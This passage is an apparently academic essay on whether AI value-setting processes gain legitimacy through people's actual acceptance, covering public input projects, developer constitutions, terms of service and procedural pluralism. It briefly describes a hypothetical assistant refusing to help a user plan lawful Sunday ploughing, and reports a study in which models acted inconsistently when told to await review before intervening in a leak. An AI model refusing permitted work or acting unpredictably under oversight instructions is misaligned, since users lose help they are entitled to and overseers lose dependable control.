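Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which of the two rules people find more intuitive. They asked adults in the United States to imagine advising a health department and to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals, which differed in how much they would help each of three equally large groups. In one scenario, a proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for each group. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal cut has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

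The researchers generated 19,657 scenarios of this kind, and the two rules disagreed in only 162. They tested 18 of these in four contexts each, with three participants per context, for a total of 216 responses. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 responses matched the product rule, 37 matched the sum rule, and 63 were for the remaining proposal. When participants saw a bar chart in which the proposal selected by the sum rule covered the largest area, 165 responses still matched the product rule and only 26 matched the sum rule.

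The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. In separate scenarios where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses chose it without a chart, compared with 97 when people saw the bar chart. The first figure is not much better than guessing, so the results with charts are probably the better guide to what people think.

But the participants were advising on other people's gains and had nothing to lose. Every proposal also left each group at least as well off as it would have been with no agreement, so nobody had to judge a policy like P1. The study gives good evidence that these Americans thought the product's compromises fairer than the sum's, but it doesn't show that a group would accept its own share.

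### Asking the public

Some developers have asked members of the public what principles an AI system should follow. The best-known example is Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. It builds on constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and one AI model uses them to judge another's answers during training. About 1,000 American adults voted on possible principles and could propose their own. They disagreed, for example, about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. Anthropic kept the principles that had wide support across the main opinion groups, left out those that divided the groups, and used the resulting list to train a model.

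This is a partial test of actual acceptance. Real people voted, and a principle that appealed only to the larger group did not make the list. But a minority could only keep a principle off the list. The trained model still had to respond when a user asked about a disputed question, and the participants had not agreed on how it should. They also did not accept anything on behalf of the millions of people outside the sample.

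*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) comes closer to asking people whether they accept an outcome they didn't choose. In its process, people say what they think an AI should pay attention to in a particular situation, then judge whether one such value is wiser than another. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", which becomes the target for training. They tried this with 500 Americans on deliberately divisive questions, including how to advise someone considering an abortion. Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants thought the graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

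That is impressive agreement on such a subject, but under the universal form of actual contractualism, the remaining 11 per cent would be enough to make the graph illegitimate. Under the relational form, the graph might have some authority over those who accepted it, but none over the others. Calling a result fair is also a weaker endorsement than agreeing to live by it.

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* notes that most of them aimed at general principles, but argues that it is often unclear whether a system has upheld a principle, or what it should do when two conflict. The valley's households had this problem with the farmhands' day off, because they agreed on the rule but not on its purpose.

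In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to compare possible answers to sensitive questions. It then checked their judgments against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI made the final decision, adopting some of the changes that people's judgments pointed to and rejecting others.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic. According to a summary by MINT, their research group, they argue that crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings, and constitutional AI all fail to give a morally controversial answer political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree. They are right if the answer has to be legitimate for the people who disagree with it. But these methods can still help an actual contractualist, because they show what people already accept and where they disagree.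 A developer needs to know this before proposing a rule that each of them might accept.

### What developers tell their models to do

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information about contested political and moral questions and, by default, to withhold its own opinions on the most heated ones. Anthropic also asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept. OpenAI similarly tells its models, in its Model Spec, to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly. The Model Spec also ranks instructions, so that businesses and users can change many defaults but not the most basic rules.

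These standards mostly depend on what people could reasonably accept, which Anthropic itself has to judge. Its wording is close to Scanlon's or Nagel's. The defaults that users can change are closer to actual acceptance, because a user who changes one has shown what she wants. But a user who leaves one alone may never have noticed it.

Balance is not neutral either, since the devout farmer may think it wrong to present keeping the holy day as one of several reasonable options. A developer also has to decide which questions are contested. Few people want a balanced answer about whether slavery was wrong, but in a society like the one Harman describes, where everyone accepted slavery, a balanced assistant might have presented no objection to it. Gabriel similarly warns developers not to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, because some of it may be badly mistaken.

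Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to writing values down as ordinary text. They think such documents mix people's values with slogans and other signals, and leave a model to work out what the text means in new situations. They give the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They propose more structured descriptions that would separate what someone cares about from mere habits and addictions. This could help, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to avoid imposing any single vision of a good life, but a person whose deepest concern was classified as a passing fad could fairly say that someone else's view had been imposed on them.

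Even a document that everyone accepted would not guarantee that a model followed it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a factory and detects a chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for a legal review before it intervenes. In the basic version of each dilemma, the researchers measured coherence without specifying a right choice. They checked whether a model chose consistently when they reworded the situation without changing anything morally relevant, whether its choices changed in an orderly way as the stakes rose, and whether it chose predictably instead of almost at random. In other versions, they checked whether the model took an option that everyone with a stake preferred and the people in charge allowed. Over 10,500 trials per model, no model behaved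 coherently across all three jobs, and rewording alone could change how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

Three forced choices between two actions are a narrow test, and a model might do better at ordinary requests. But a user who accepts a rule does not get that rule if the model follows it only under some wordings.

### Clicking "I agree"

Nearly everyone who uses a commercial AI system has accepted its terms of service. A user who clicks "I agree" openly declares her consent, which is more than Locke requires for tacit consent. On Simmons's account, though, she must also know what she is agreeing to, and most people don't read the terms.

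If she does read them, she will probably find rules about how she may use the service, such as a ban on writing malware, and a clause that lets the company change it. By agreeing, she may take on a duty to follow those rules, and she gives the company some authority over how its product works, but she doesn't accept the moral conception behind its answers. If the company changes its model's answers about euthanasia next month, she has at most permitted the change, and her click is no evidence that she agrees with the new answers.

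How much the click means also depends on how easily she can refuse. If she knows the terms and stays when she could easily switch to several other assistants, she resembles Hume's foreigner. If her employer requires her to use this one, or every company has the same rules, she is closer to the man on the ship. Her agreement also binds only her, and not the tenant who receives the landlord's letter and never accepted the terms.

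### Assistants people can leave and systems they can't

Suppose an assistant won't help Edith plan her ploughing on the holy day. The company has declined to help, as a shopkeeper might, but it has not stopped her from ploughing or claimed a right to her obedience, and she can try a different assistant. If the assistant also tells her that she would be doing wrong, it comes closer to blaming her. Even so, an assistant that users can adjust or leave needs much less acceptance from them than a government does. The difference shrinks if people depend on one or two assistants for most of what they read and write, because leaving is then harder and the company's view of the holy day reaches everybody.

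Letting users adjust an assistant does not protect other people from it. Levine and colleagues think an assistant should be only "reasonably" steerable, so that its user can't use it to do others severe or permanent harm, or to stop other people's AI agents from achieving their goals. This limit has to apply even to a user who rejects it. An actual contractualist can defend it as Locke would, by saying that the duty not to harm others never depended on acceptance, and that the company needs no authority over the user to refuse to take part in the harm.

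Some systems make or guide decisions about people who never chose to use them. Gabriel mentions the algorithms that recommend whether American prisoners should get parole. Critics say these algorithms depart from the standards of fairness that the justice system is supposed to follow. A prisoner can't change the algorithm's settings or choose a different one. Similarly, if the valley's council let an AI system run the sluice gate, Edith could not opt out, because the water would reach her fields whatever she thought of the system.

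The buyer's acceptance of such a system has no bearing on whether the system may decide for anyone else. A parole board that has authority over a prisoner may be able to delegate some of its work to a program. If the board has no such authority, a more accurate program won't give it any, though the program may make the board's decisions less unjust. At a minimum, someone should have to explain the decision to the prisoner in terms he could reasonably be expected to accept, and he should be able to appeal to a person who can change it. The council would also need to ask the households about the gate before buying the program, since they could hardly withdraw afterwards.

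### Who frames the question

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that a system can represent many views and still leave the people it affects with no authority over how it frames their disagreement. Mushkani calls variety in a system's answers "outcome pluralism". "Procedural pluralism" requires that people also have a say over the system's categories, what it counts as evidence, how it combines their judgments, and how it can be revised.

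In one of the cases Mushkani discusses, 30 community organisations took part in a two-year project to train an image generator to design more inclusive public spaces. Participants came up with 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then compared images 37,710 times, and the developers used majority votes to turn the results into simple preferences for training. The new model's images beat the old model's more often than not, but people frequently had no preference. Mushkani thinks some of these neutral answers may have reflected real disagreement, or too little evidence in a picture, which a vote between two images can't record.

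The evidence is limited to 11 expert interviews and three cases from Mushkani's own related research, all about cities, but the same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose a developer asks all 100 households how an assistant should answer questions about the holy day, and trains it to give the eighty's view and the twenty's view equal space. The developer has decided that there are two views and that the question is about religion. The Coles belong to neither side, because they think everyone ought to rest but nobody should enforce it. The farmhands might say the real issue is who pays them for a day off.

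Mushkani wants the people a system affects to be able to contest such decisions and, in some cases, to revise or veto them. If each person could veto any category, a system would have hardly any categories left, just as Di's ranking left the farmers with no rule for the gate. A right to raise objections and get a reasoned answer is easier to grant, but the developer would still decide which objections succeed. If it rejected the Coles' objection, they could stop using the chatbot, but they could not stop using the program that runs the sluice.
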